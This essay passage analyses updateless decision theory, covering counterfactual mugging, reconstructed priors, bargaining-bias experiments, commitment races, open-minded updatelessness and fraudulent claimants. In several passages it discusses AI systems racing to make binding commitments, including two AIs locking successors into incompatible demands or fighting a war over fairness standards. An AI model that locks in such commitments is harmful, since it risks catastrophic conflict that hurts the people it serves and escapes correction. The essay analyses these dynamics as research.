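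However, the agent doesn't need to care about a world that never happened to pay in this case. After heads, it could reason that if it refuses now, it would almost certainly have refused on tails, so Omega will have predicted that and will pay nothing. Refusing then gets it $0 and paying gets it $9,900, in the actual world. An updateful agent can reason this way if it treats its two decisions as linked, so LessWrong's summary, that an updateful agent receives nothing, holds only for one that treats them as separate. The case therefore doesn't settle the original mugging, where nothing the agent does after tails can bring it any money.

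The link between what an agent does after heads and what it would have done after tails can also be weak. If Omega asked for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, an agent might well pay the smaller sum and refuse the larger, so paying after heads would be little evidence that it would have paid after tails. A re-picking agent ignores the link anyway, because its argument for refusing after heads assumes that it would have paid after tails.

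Leong's later version, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows the loss more vividly. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you the result and the rules, and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope and, if it predicted that you would not have paid, does you $1 million worth of damage. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent that always pays loses $1 and one that never pays loses $1 million. To justify refusing, the agent that never pays needs a prior that gives the outcome it didn't see a probability of less than about one in a million.

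One commenter argued that there is no reason to pay, because the self who saw the coin land the other way doesn't exist and so can't be punished. Someone replied that in that case Omega has correctly predicted a refusal, and the punishment falls on the commenter who does exist. That reply is right given the rules as stated. A stronger objection is that the refined version is a threat, whereas the original offers a reward. Some people think you should accept offers but not give in to threats, because giving in invites more of them. The case therefore needs the added assumption that nobody will ever find out and that Omega will never do this again.

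The same thing happens outside these puzzles whenever an agent uses the result it has seen to construct its prior. If the reconstructed prior gives nearly all its weight to that result, the best policy by that prior recommends the same act as the agent's present beliefs would with its other choices held fixed. The agent has become updateful, though it may still call itself updateless, and a predictor will treat it as updateful. In the original mugging, Omega therefore pays it nothing on heads. Judged from before the toss, the habit costs the agent an expected $4,950.

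### Would the other outcome have led to the same prior?

The dilemma suggests testing whether R(heads), the prior that the agent would reconstruct after seeing heads, is the same as R(tails), the one it would reconstruct after seeing tails.

If an agent reconstructs the same prior whatever it observes, and breaks ties the same way each time, then all its actions belong to a single policy that is best under that prior. It can't end up never paying in the dilemma, because no prior supports that policy. The agent that went from 99.5% to 0.5% doesn't meet this condition. An agent in the original mugging also doesn't meet it if it would have called the coin fair after heads, when a fair coin supports the policy that earns $10,000, but concludes after tails that it always thought heads very unlikely.

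The test only excludes priors that change with the result, so a bad prior can pass. An agent passes if it gives heads a prior of 99.5% whichever way the coin lands, but it loses $100 every time the coin lands tails.

An obvious objection is that some priors should change with the result. Suppose the agent doesn't know how Omega's coin is weighted and considers every weighting equally likely. Before the toss, its probability for heads is 1/2. But the toss is evidence about the weighting. By Laplace's rule of succession, the agent should give another toss of the same coin a 2/3 probability of heads after seeing heads, and 1/3 after seeing tails. If it wants its reconstructed prior to reflect the coin's actual weighting, these look like the best estimates. They differ, so the agent fails the test, even though it has reasoned correctly about the coin and hasn't favoured itself.

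At Omega's usual stakes the failure is harmless, since 1/3 and 2/3 both lie well inside the range where always paying is best. But suppose that in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma Omega pays only $150 in return for $100. Always paying is then worth $50. Paying on tails only is better if h is above 60%, and paying on heads only is better if h is below 40%. The agent puts h at 2/3 after heads and at 1/3 after tails, so it refuses in either case and ends up with nothing, just as the self-serving agent did.

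So an agent can fail the test, and lose by failing it, without being biased in its own favour. Its estimates of the coin were sound, but it was wrong to use them as a prior because they already reflected the toss that the prior was supposed to leave out.

Other revisions cause no problem. If the agent finds an old diary recording its past beliefs about coins, it can revise its prior to match, and R(heads) will still equal R(tails), because the diary entry would have been the same whichever way this coin landed. Similarly, Demski's designers have narrowed humanity's prior to two candidates, and the system they build can look for evidence about which is correct, as long as that evidence doesn't depend on the outcome the system is about to act on.

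The hard cases are those in which the agent could have got the evidence after only one of the outcomes. Suppose a witness comes forward after tails, but would have stayed at home after heads. A strict test would require the agent to ignore the witness, which seems too much if the witness has something true and relevant to say about what the agent used to believe. The agent can also ask whether it would have drawn the same conclusion from the same witness if the stakes had been reversed, so that the conclusion cost it money. Unlike the strict test, this question separates self-interest from evidence. The agent still has reason to use both, because the strict test is the one that detects whether a predictor can make it pay for its revisions.

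Both questions are hard to answer because they are about what the agent would have thought in a situation it isn't in, and an agent that has skewed its prior to suit itself can skew its answer too. No one can observe the same person in both situations, but experimenters can get close by giving many people identical evidence and randomly assigning each to a side.

### The same case file, read from two sides

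The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Students of law and public policy negotiated in pairs over a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had read them. They also knew that a judge had decided on an award after reading the same material, but the experimenters kept the amount, $30,560, secret until the end.

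Before negotiating, each participant wrote down what they thought a fair settlement would be and what they thought the judge had awarded. Landeo explains that the other side never saw the answers, so nobody had a tactical reason to exaggerate, and that a guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. One of Meacham's suggestions for reconstructing a prior is to ask what an ideal subject in the agent's situation would have believed at the start. Like guessing the award, this requires someone with a stake to work out what someone without one would think.

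The pairs then had six five-minute rounds to settle. In each round both sides submitted a figure, and if the driver offered at least as much as the motorcyclist asked, they settled at the midpoint. Otherwise each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. If the pair never settled, the judge's award applied. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) gives each side's total fees in that case as $25,000, which left the motorcyclist with $5,560 and cost the driver $55,560. Almost any early settlement between those figures would have been better for both.

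The experiment's two groups differed only in when they learned their roles. Some pairs knew who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver before they opened the file. Others learned their roles just before the negotiation, after they had read the file and written down their estimates. The experimenters expected people to find it easier to read the evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made.

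Of the pairs that learned their roles last, 94% settled, compared with 72% of those that learned them first. Estimates of the award and of a fair settlement differed by role only among people who had known their role while reading. After the negotiation, participants also rated how much weight a judge would give to eight points for each side, and role affected these ratings more when people had known it from the start.

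In an earlier experiment by the same team, published in 1993 and based on the same lawsuit, plaintiffs predicted awards $14,527 higher on average than defendants did, a difference of nearly half the actual award. Their figures for a fair settlement were $17,709 higher.

The timing of the roles matters because earlier findings were only correlations. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators judged fairness in their own favour, and that strikes lasted longer when this bias was stronger. But stubborn people might both hold biased views and refuse to settle, without one causing the other. Randomly assigning people to get their roles early or late rules that out, since stubborn people should be equally common in both groups. Autor adds that once the analysis accounts for how differently the two sides saw the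 case, the timing of the roles no longer seems to affect settlement.

The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because they found that people who knew their role gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side, which accounted for the entire drop in settlements. The replication supports this mechanism more than it supports the original numbers, and the 1995 gap of 22 percentage points probably overestimates the effect of knowing one's role under tight control.

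Students playing for a few dollars may not be typical either, but Babcock and colleagues point to signs of the same bias in experienced trial lawyers and in people who negotiate teachers' contracts. In a survey that Autor discusses, teachers' unions and school boards named the districts they regarded as comparable to their own, and their choices reflected a self-serving bias. Autor cautions that this was not an experiment and negotiators may have given strategic answers. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 students at twelve American law schools to one side or the other of an injury case, also cite earlier research in which lawyers and law students, on average, judged fairness in their own client's favour.

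*Creating Convergence* tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students, using the motorcycle case again. Everyone learned their role before reading. About half the pairs then read a short note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list the weaknesses in theirs. Among the other pairs, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs that listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero with so few pairs, and 4% failed to settle. Their average legal costs were also about half as high.

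Part of that could be because the students guessed what the experimenters wanted, as Babcock and colleagues acknowledge, although the students' course grades depended on how well they negotiated. The note alone is unlikely to explain the result, because in earlier work members of the same team simply told disputants about the bias, and neither the size of the bias nor the rate of settlement changed. Those disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

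That finding is awkward for an agent reconstructing a prior, because knowing that people pick self-serving priors may only make it suspicious of everyone else's. Writing down the case for the prior it would rather not have had looks more promising, at least if the agent reasons as people do. Learning one's position last also works, but people in a real road accident know from the outset which side they are on, as Babcock and colleagues remark. Anyone who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed also knows their position from the outset.

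## How can an opponent gain by making the agent aware of a new possibility?

An agent can skew its own prior, and an opponent can skew it too, without lying, by making the agent aware of a possibility it had not considered. The best policy under the revised prior may then be the one that suits the opponent.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin work through such a case in *Open-minded updatelessness*. Their agent has committed to a plan before thinking of everything relevant to it. Agents have a reason to be this careless when they are racing each other to commit.

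### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window and making sure the other driver sees it, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo generalised this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), which considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts, regardless of how the situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would badly damage their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does, so each wants to commit as early as possible. Each would also like to learn more before doing anything drastic,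 but Kokotajlo expects them to rush and commit much too soon.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knew about the other when it committed, not on the clock. If you have already worked out that your opponent will throw out the wheel, you are in the weaker position, even if they won't do it until tomorrow. Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), points out that you can end up there just by thinking harder about your opponent. Because you may regret what you find out, you have a reason to commit before you think about them.

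If both sides do this, they can commit themselves to a disastrous outcome. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for fair division. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

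Going updateless is like making many commitments at once, and an agent gains an advantage if others know it has done so. Macé and colleagues therefore expect races to push agents into becoming updateless early, when they have thought of few possibilities. They worry most about early AI systems, which might fail to conceive of, for example, the other side's idea of fairness.

An agent whose first prior left out some possibilities will eventually think of one that would have changed its plan. A closed-minded agent keeps the plan anyway. It stays consistent over time, but it can't correct for what its first prior left out. It may even have no instructions to follow, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids the move it had planned.

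An open-minded agent revises its prior to the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0, covering everything it can now conceive of. It then switches to the policy that is best under the revised prior. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent doesn't treat what it has just seen as evidence for one possibility over another.

### Alice and the crazy predictor

Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that knows exactly how she will respond to each of its moves. The predictor moves first, Alice sees the move, and then she makes hers. Her payoffs are as follows:

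| | Predictor swerves | Predictor dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | 0 | −10 |
| Alice swerves | between −1 and 0 | −1 |

If Alice is updateful, she swerves when the predictor dares, since −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. If she is updateless, she can adopt the policy of daring no matter what the predictor does. The predictor foresees that too and swerves, so she gets 0 and never has to carry out the part of her policy that would get her −10, which is daring when the predictor dares.

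Now suppose there are two types of predictor. A normal one foresees Alice's policy and makes the move that is best for itself. A crazy one dares whatever her policy is. This can be rational, since the predictor might simply like crashing. Macé and colleagues also count a predictor as crazy if it dares by mistake or because it wrongly expected her to swerve. They suggest that in real bargaining, the crazy type could be someone committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of.

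Write p for the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, while a crazy one crashes into her and she gets −10. The policy is therefore worth

0 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = −10p

If she would swerve when dared, both types dare and she gets −1 either way. Swerving is the better policy when p is above 1/10.

The problem arises if Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, which dare no matter what. She goes updateless, plans always to dare, and is certain that the predictor will swerve. The predictor then dares, which her prior doesn't allow for, so she looks for an explanation and realizes that the predictor might be crazy. She might also suspect that she misperceived the move, but the example leaves that possibility out.

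An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors before the game began. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that specialists lack a satisfactory account of how to revise beliefs in such cases. For illustration, Macé and colleagues split the probability equally between the two types, though they call this unrealistic. With p at 1/2, always daring is worth −5 and swerving when dared is worth −1, so Alice swerves.

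A normal predictor can foresee all of this. Alice's policy is to dare if she sees the predictor swerve, or if she sees it dare but hasn't thought of crazy predictors. If she sees it dare and has thought of them, she swerves. The normal predictor knows that a dare will make her think of them, so it dares and wins. It would have swerved if Alice had been unable to imagine a crazy opponent or had refused to take the idea into account.

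| Alice's response to the dare | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected value at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan and dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Revise the prior and swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Effect of revising | −1 | +9 | +4 |

The revision leaves Alice 1 worse off if the predictor is normal and 9 better off if it is crazy. Her revised prior gives each case probability 1/2, so by that prior she gains 4 on average. More generally, if the predictor is crazy with probability p, her average gain is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1.

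Alice can't tell from the dare which type of predictor she has met, because both types dare when she is disposed to swerve. If she were disposed to keep daring, only a crazy predictor would dare. If she saw a dare, she would know that a crash was coming, and her plan would still require her to drive into it.

Alice fails the test of reconstructing the same prior whatever she observes. Her prior leaves out crazy predictors if she sees a swerve, but gives them a probability of 1/2 if she sees a dare. A normal predictor gains from this difference by daring. But passing the test would not have helped her. If she had thought of crazy predictors before the game and given them a probability of 1/2, she would have had the same prior after either move. A normal predictor would still have dared and won, because anyone who considers crazy predictors that likely has to give way to normal ones too.

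### Ex ante optimal or unexploitable

Macé and colleagues define exploitability by looking for an adversary that benefits from making the agent think of something new. An agent's way of choosing policies is exploitable if, in some decision problem and for some priors, there is a type of adversary for which two conditions hold:

1. The adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness.
2. The policies that then look best to the agent do worse against this adversary than the policies that looked best before. Both expected utilities are the ones the agent calculates with its new awareness.

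A normal predictor meets both conditions. Its best move is to dare, which makes Alice think of crazy predictors. She then prefers to swerve, which gets her −1 against a normal predictor. She would have got 0 by always daring.

The second condition covers only the adversary that exploits the agent, so it includes the 1 that Alice loses to a normal predictor but not the 9 that she saves against a crazy one. An agent can therefore be exploitable and still do better on average than an agent that isn't.

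Macé and colleagues offer two versions of open-minded updatelessness. In the ex ante optimal version, the agent revises its prior every time its awareness grows. It then follows the best policy, judged from time 0, that matches what it has done so far. The unexploitable version works the same way unless revising would make the agent exploitable, in which case the agent keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

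No rule can guarantee both ex ante optimality and unexploitability. Suppose p is above 1/10, and Alice has seen a dare and thought of crazy predictors. She has to swerve to be ex ante optimal, but she has to dare to be unexploitable. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can bring up something that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favour. It arises if the change is bad for the agent in the worlds where this adversary brings it up, but good on average over all the worlds in the revised prior.

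The conflict depends on Alice not knowing which kind of predictor is in the other car. A normal predictor wins by doing exactly what a crazy one would do. If Alice could tell them apart, she would dare against normal predictors and swerve against crazy ones, for an expected payoff of −0.5 at p = 1/2.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version because they think the unexploitable version gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. An unexploitable Alice chooses a policy worth −5 by her own revised prior when she could have −1. She can't count on avoiding that choice. A crazy predictor always dares, so she will think of crazy predictors whenever she is about to crash into one.

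This is a good argument if Alice's revised p is right, though she gains little when p is just above 1/10. At 11%, revising is worth 0.1 on average, and 89% of the time she just loses to a normal predictor. If she settles on 1/2 when she should have settled on 1%, she accepts a certain loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. An opponent only has to persuade her that more than one driver in ten is crazy.

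Even an agent that prefers the ex ante optimal version might choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons. Open-mindedness might take too much computation, the agent might fear that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or other agents might treat closed-minded agents differently. The last reason could apply in Chicken, since opponents may find a fixed plan easier to simulate and so be more easily deterred by it. But Alice would have to close her mind before the dare, when she doesn't yet know which possibility she would be refusing to consider.

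A closed mind can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. Suppose somebody proposes a division of $100, and Alice can accept it or leave them both with nothing. She is afraid of ending up with nothing, so she commits to accepting any offer above $20, and the proposer offers $21. She then hears of Eliezer Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. If she refused $21 offers 40% of the time, the proposer could expect only 0.6 × $79, or about $47, and would do better to offer an even split. If Alice is closed-minded, she goes on accepting $21. The proposer had no reason to mention the policy in this case, because it would have helped her.

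### Does the race start again?

Kokotajlo, commenting on the essay, thought that open-minded agents would end up in the same race. If everybody acts on a reconstructed prior and revises it on meeting a strategy they hadn't thought of, you can change other people's priors by doing something strange. For example, you might commit to an extreme punishment for anybody who refuses your demands. The others had never imagined such a commitment, so they add it to their priors, find that giving in is the best policy, and do so. Since everyone can see that this works, everyone has a reason to do it first.

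One of the authors replied that the agent is no worse off than if it had been fully aware from the start. It would have wanted to swerve then too, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that. Kokotajlo was not reassured, because the same seems true of ordinary threats. If you had known from the start that somebody would threaten you, you would have wanted to give in, yet people who give in to threats are plainly exploitable.

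The answer was that knowing a threat is coming is different from knowing that it might come. Alice should give in if crazy predictors were likely enough at time 0, which is a more demanding condition than having one in front of her. The difference matters when crazy predictors are rare:

| Kind of agent | Expected value at p = 5% | Expected value at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | −1 | −1 |
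| Closed-minded updateless | −0.5 | −5 |
| Open-minded updateless | −0.5 | −1 |

An updateful Alice swerves at every dare, however rare crazy predictors are, so every normal predictor beats her. A closed-minded Alice never swerves, however common crazy predictors are. An open-minded Alice does at least as well as either, judged by her revised prior. When Kokotajlo asked what the proposal achieves, Clifton answered, roughly, that agents may commit themselves based on a poor prior because they think it dangerous to keep thinking, whereas an open-minded agent can keep thinking and improve its prior.

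The table assumes, however, that the share of crazy predictors is fixed. In Kokotajlo's story, people commit to crazy strategies because doing so works, so p depends on how Alice is disposed to react. Suppose that 30% of the drivers she might meet have thrown out their steering wheels, but that five-sixths of these are normal predictors who did it only because they foresaw that she would swerve. If she uses 30% as her p, always daring comes to −3 and swerving looks better. But if she were disposed always to dare, these normal predictors would have kept their wheels and swerved. Only the remaining 5% would have crashed into her, so always daring is worth −0.5.

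Macé and colleagues define an updateless policy using the probability of each outcome supposing that Alice follows that policy, so an open-minded agent doesn't have to give in to strategies that others adopt only because it would give in. But it does have to take into account drivers who threw out their steering wheels before working out what it would do. They would keep driving straight at Alice whatever her policy was, so they belong in p. A commitment race produces drivers like these, and if enough people rush to commit, p rises above 1/10 and Alice swerves even if she counts correctly.

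So Kokotajlo is right that the race continues. But taking part becomes more dangerous, because someone who commits without knowing Alice's policy might face an Alice who has good reason to dare.

Kokotajlo also allowed that a reconstructed prior may be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, because a move that the prior already accounts for leaves it unchanged. If Alice has settled on 5%, another hundred dares don't raise it, unless she takes them as evidence about what her prior should have been. Her opponents would have to keep finding things she hasn't thought of. But one success can have a lasting effect. If the first dare leads her to settle on 1/2, she will swerve for everybody who dares her afterwards.

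Kokotajlo also raised a doubt about what the agent learns by reasoning. On Kokotajlo's reading, a reconstruction sets aside what the agent has observed but keeps what it has worked out. An agent could then still lose a race by working out that its opponent will never back down. It's also unclear whether anyone can separate the two kinds of knowledge cleanly. One author conceded that nobody knows how to assign prior probabilities to mathematical claims, but called this a problem for every theory that needs such probabilities. The problem is therefore not specific to open-mindedness, but an agent in a race would still face it.

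### When the opponent chooses what to reveal

In the same exchange, Clifton made the more general claim that if you revise your prior only when your awareness grows, other people gain an incentive to make you aware of things, but only of things you would have wanted to know about ex ante. This seems right in Alice's game at p = 1/2. The normal predictor makes her think of crazy predictors for selfish reasons, but by her revised prior, thinking of them is worth 4 to her.

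Alice's game has only one possibility to reveal, though. When there are several, an opponent can reveal some and keep quiet about the rest. Suppose that p should be 20%, and that there is something else Alice hasn't thought of. There is a 50% chance that an onlooker is watching, and if she gives way to a dare, the onlooker will come back later and extract concessions that cost her another 4. By a prior that includes both possibilities, always daring is worth −2. Swerving when dared is worth

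−1 − 0.5 × 4 = −3

What Alice does depends on how much of this she has thought of:

| What Alice has thought of | What she does when dared | Value by the complete prior |
|---|---|---|
| Neither possibility | Dares | −2 |
| Crazy predictors only | Swerves | −3 |
| Crazy predictors and the onlooker | Dares | −2 |

If she has thought only of crazy predictors, she expects −2 from daring and −1 from swerving, so she swerves. She would have been better off hearing nothing, even though what she learned was true and she gave it the right weight. A normal predictor can make her swerve in this way by daring and not mentioning the onlooker.

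Clifton's claim therefore holds if the agent becomes aware of everything relevant, but it can fail if the agent becomes aware of only part of it. Clifton defended open-mindedness by arguing that the right standard is the prior the agent would have if it were fully aware. By that standard, an agent that learns of only some relevant possibilities can do worse than one that learns of none, and an opponent who knows more than the agent can choose which possibilities to reveal.

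An opponent can also gain without hiding anything, if the agent gives new possibilities too much weight. Suppose the correct probability of crazy predictors is 2%, but Alice splits her prior equally between all the types she can think of. Once she learns about crazy predictors, she switches from a policy worth −0.2 under the correct prior to one worth −1. She would have wanted ex ante to know about them, since accurate knowledge does no harm here, but she wouldn't have wanted to react as she does.

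Selective disclosure also gives an agent less reason to defer to its better-informed later self. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes that an agent can reasonably trust beliefs it doesn't yet hold. Alice may think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has more information, and she may think the same of her own later beliefs. Open-mindedness relies on this trust, because the agent's earlier self lets a more aware self decide what the plan should have been. But Alice has less reason to trust her later self if an opponent chooses which possibilities she becomes aware of.

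Alice could respond by treating selective disclosure as another possibility in her prior. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* defended open-minded updatelessness in a similar way, arguing that an open-minded agent can decide to stop revising its prior if it knows of specific reasons why continuing would be harmful and gives them enough weight. The commenter thought it arbitrary to assume that revising does more harm than good when the agent knows of no such reasons.

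Alice should keep daring if the expected loss from whatever her opponent has left out is more than 10p − 1, the amount she otherwise gains by swerving. This threshold is 1 at p = 20% and 4 at p = 50%.

Suspicion can also hurt the agent, because a predictor that really is crazy makes her aware of crazy predictors in the same way, by daring. If she discounts everything she first hears of from an opponent, she will discount the warning when it is genuine, and she will be closed-minded again. And she can estimate the hidden harm only by guessing at possibilities she hasn't thought of, and an opponent can influence those guesses too.

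### The price of a revocable commitment

Another commenter, Dagon, objected to the whole approach, arguing that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Suppose that in the usual version of Chicken, Alice is more than 99.9% sure that she is moving first against a rational opponent, so she commits to daring. If she can revoke the commitment, and her opponent commits in the meantime, she will now prefer to swerve, but she would have done better with a commitment that both of them knew to be firm.

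Dagon also thought that awareness growth was irrelevant, and that Alice should estimate how many of her opponents are crazy and then calculate whether to commit. She can't reasonably expect to raise that estimate later, because if she expected to, she should raise it now.

One author replied that Alice doesn't expect this, because she has never conceived of crazy opponents and so has no estimate to raise. The author agreed that she should set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", since this might stop her from making a bad commitment. But it wouldn't tell her what to do once she had thought of crazy predictors. She would still have to decide whether to judge her commitment by her old prior or by the one she now thinks she should have had. She gives up nothing by revoking the commitment if she judges it by the second prior.

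The two sides calculate the same thing from different priors. If a fraction q of opponents would dare whatever Alice's policy was, a firm commitment to daring is worth −10q. A revocable commitment is worth −1 if she meets a dare by settling on a p above 1/10. Revocability leaves her worse off when q is below 1/10 and better off when it is above. Dagon is therefore right under Alice's original prior, where q is 0, and the paper is right under her revised prior, where q is 1/2. In practice the answer depends on the actual distribution of opponents, which Dagon complained the model leaves out.

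Dagon's objection becomes more serious if the opponent can choose when to trigger a revision. A normal predictor with this choice will trigger one whenever it would gain, and it has no reason to correct a p that is too high. The more of Alice's opponents are like this, the lower q is, and the more she loses by being open to revision.

Soto describes the general trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. If your act depends on what your opponent does, you can avoid a crash, but your opponent gains power over your act. You can keep that power by ignoring what they do, but then you can't respond to what you learn. Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness is a way to explore which partial commitments seem worth making despite this trade-off, not a way to remove it, but notes that this is contested.

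Yudkowsky disagreed with Soto's picture of updateless agents as afraid of information. He wrote that a rational agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted that but pointed out that the past self has to decide in advance which information its later acts will depend on, and can decide wrongly. No rule for making that decision works for every prior.

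Yudkowsky's answer is also incomplete when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility. Alice's past self had no wishes about crazy predictors, because it had never thought of them. She has to work out what it would have wanted if it had, and her opponent is trying to influence that reconstruction.

Never revising can also be dangerous when both sides do it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Neither can check what the other has done until later, so both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict.

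They could avoid this by each demanding 60% only if the other side has not made an incompatible commitment. But each might reason, much as Dagon does, that the other side will demand more if it sees that its opponent will back down when their demands conflict. Each would then leave out that condition and commit to 60% regardless, so their demands would add up to 120% of what there is.

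## Who can collect by claiming that they would have paid?

Alice's opponents had to risk a crash to change her prior, but somebody who wants $100 from an agent that pays Omega only has to claim that they tossed a coin, that it landed tails, and that they would have handed over $10,000 on heads. This story also explains why the agent has received nothing. Omega is honest by stipulation, but a real agent has to judge whether a stranger is telling the truth.

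People often make smaller claims of this kind. A friend says that he bet $20 on a horse for the two of you, that the horse lost, and that you owe him $10. If he would have shared the winnings, you may want to be someone who pays. If he never placed the bet, or would have kept the winnings, you just lose $10 by paying.

### A claimant who tossed no coin

Suppose the agent gives prior weight g to the claimant being genuine. A genuine claimant tosses a fair coin, predicts the agent correctly and keeps its word on heads. A fraud tosses nothing and always says the coin landed tails. A policy of paying on hearing "tails" is worth $4,950 against a genuine claimant, as before, and −$100 against a fraud. Overall it is worth

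4,950g − 100(1 − g)

and refusing is worth 0. The agent should therefore pay if g is above 2/101, or about 2%.

| Prior weight on a genuine claimant (g) | Share of demands that come from frauds | Value of the paying policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | $2,425 |
| 10% | 95% | $405 |
| 2% | 99% | $1 |
| 1% | 99.5% | −$49.50 |

The middle column is higher than 1 − g because a genuine claimant asks for money only on tails, while a fraud always asks. At g = 2%, an updateless agent pays even though 99 of every 100 people asking are frauds. Paying is worthwhile because of the money the agent receives on heads. If g is 5% and the agent meets 1,000 claimants, it can expect about 25 to give it $10,000 each, or $250,000 in total. It pays $100 to each of the other 975, or $97,500.

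An agent can also update too much. Frauds say "tails" twice as often as genuine claimants do, so the word is evidence of fraud. But if the agent lowers g for that reason, then resets the coin to even odds and applies the formula, it counts the same evidence twice. It will refuse whenever g was originally below about 3.9%, and so turn down some deals that its prior recommends.

An agent loses more if it sets aside too little of what it has heard. Suppose it trusts every stranger as readers of Nesov's problem trust Omega, and sets aside only the result of the toss. It still relies on everything else the stranger chose to say, so it puts g at 1 for anyone who tells the story. Paying then seems to be worth $4,950 every time, and the agent pays every fraud it meets.

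This agent passes the test of reconstructing the same prior after heads and after tails, because it calls the coin fair either way. It would fail if the test also covered the case in which nobody came to the door, because it would then presumably put the chance that the next stranger is an honest predictor with $10,000 to give away below 100%.

### How many frauds will come?

The agent can't treat g as fixed if people become frauds because it pays. In a small model with invented numbers, genuine claimants arrive at a steady rate, anyone may become a fraud, and each false claim costs the fraud c dollars in time and trouble, where c is less than 100.

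If the agent always pays, a fraud makes 100 − c per claim, so more frauds arrive and g falls. Once g drops below 2/101, the agent does better by refusing everyone. Frauds then lose c per claim and give up, g rises, and paying becomes worthwhile again. The process can settle only at g = 2/101, where there are 49.5 frauds for every genuine claimant. There the agent is indifferent between paying and refusing, and it pays with probability c/100, so frauds break even on average. If c is $5, the agent pays 5% of the time.

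By then the agent expects no net gain. For each genuine claimant, it expects to gain 5% of $4,950, or $247.50, and to lose the same amount to the 49.5 frauds, who together spend that much on making their claims. The model assumes that a genuine claimant rewards an agent in proportion to its probability of paying. Nesov's problem doesn't specify how Omega treats people who decide at random. If Omega rewards only those who are certain to pay, this agent gets no reward.

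The agent can do better if the frauds know its policy before they decide whether to come. Suppose it pays 4% of the time. A fraud would spend $5 to collect an average of $4, so frauds stay away. Every remaining claimant is genuine, and each is worth 4% of $4,950, or $198. The agent will find this policy only if it works out g separately for each policy it considers, instead of treating the present number of frauds as fixed. Alice had to do the same when drivers threw out their steering wheels only because she would swerve.

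### Checking what would have happened

Suppose the agent has a check that passes every genuine claimant and a fraction f of frauds. Frauds who fail collect nothing, so the break-even value of g falls to 100f/(4,950 + 100f). A check that stops nine frauds in ten lowers it from about 2% to 0.2%. The effect on entry matters more. If the agent pays everyone who passes, a fraud collects an average of 100f dollars, so with c at $5, frauds profit only if more than one in twenty gets through. A check that stops 96% of frauds would let the agent pay everyone who passes and keep nearly all of the $4,950.

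The check has to provide evidence of what the claimant would have done if the coin had landed heads. Proof that it landed tails helps little, because a fraud can toss a real coin and say nothing when it lands heads. The agent then loses $100 only half as often, and the break-even g falls only to 1%. Your friend's losing betting slip has the same weakness, since he may have winning slips that he never mentioned. You would have much better evidence if he had shown you the slip before the race and promised in writing to share the winnings, or if the claimant had left $10,000 with a third party before the toss.

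A public record of each claimant's past flips could also help. A genuine claimant's coin lands heads about half the time, so about half the people it has dealt with should have had a chance of being paid. If ten people in a row have heard "tails", the claimant either is a fraud or has had a run that a fair coin produces once in 1,024 tries. To fake a better record, a fraud has to hand out real prizes of $10,000 or find accomplices who will say they received them. A fraud can also escape a bad record by changing its name after every few claims, so the record protects only agents that refuse claimants without one.

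In thought experiments, writers often add that a predictor has made such offers for years and has never been known to be wrong. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* treats this detail as significant, though it grants that it can look like padding meant to win over reluctant readers. It says that a coin counts as fair if its toss fits naturally into a sequence that comes out close to half heads and has no pattern an agent could exploit. When a stranger with no history makes the offer, there is no such sequence to place the toss in.

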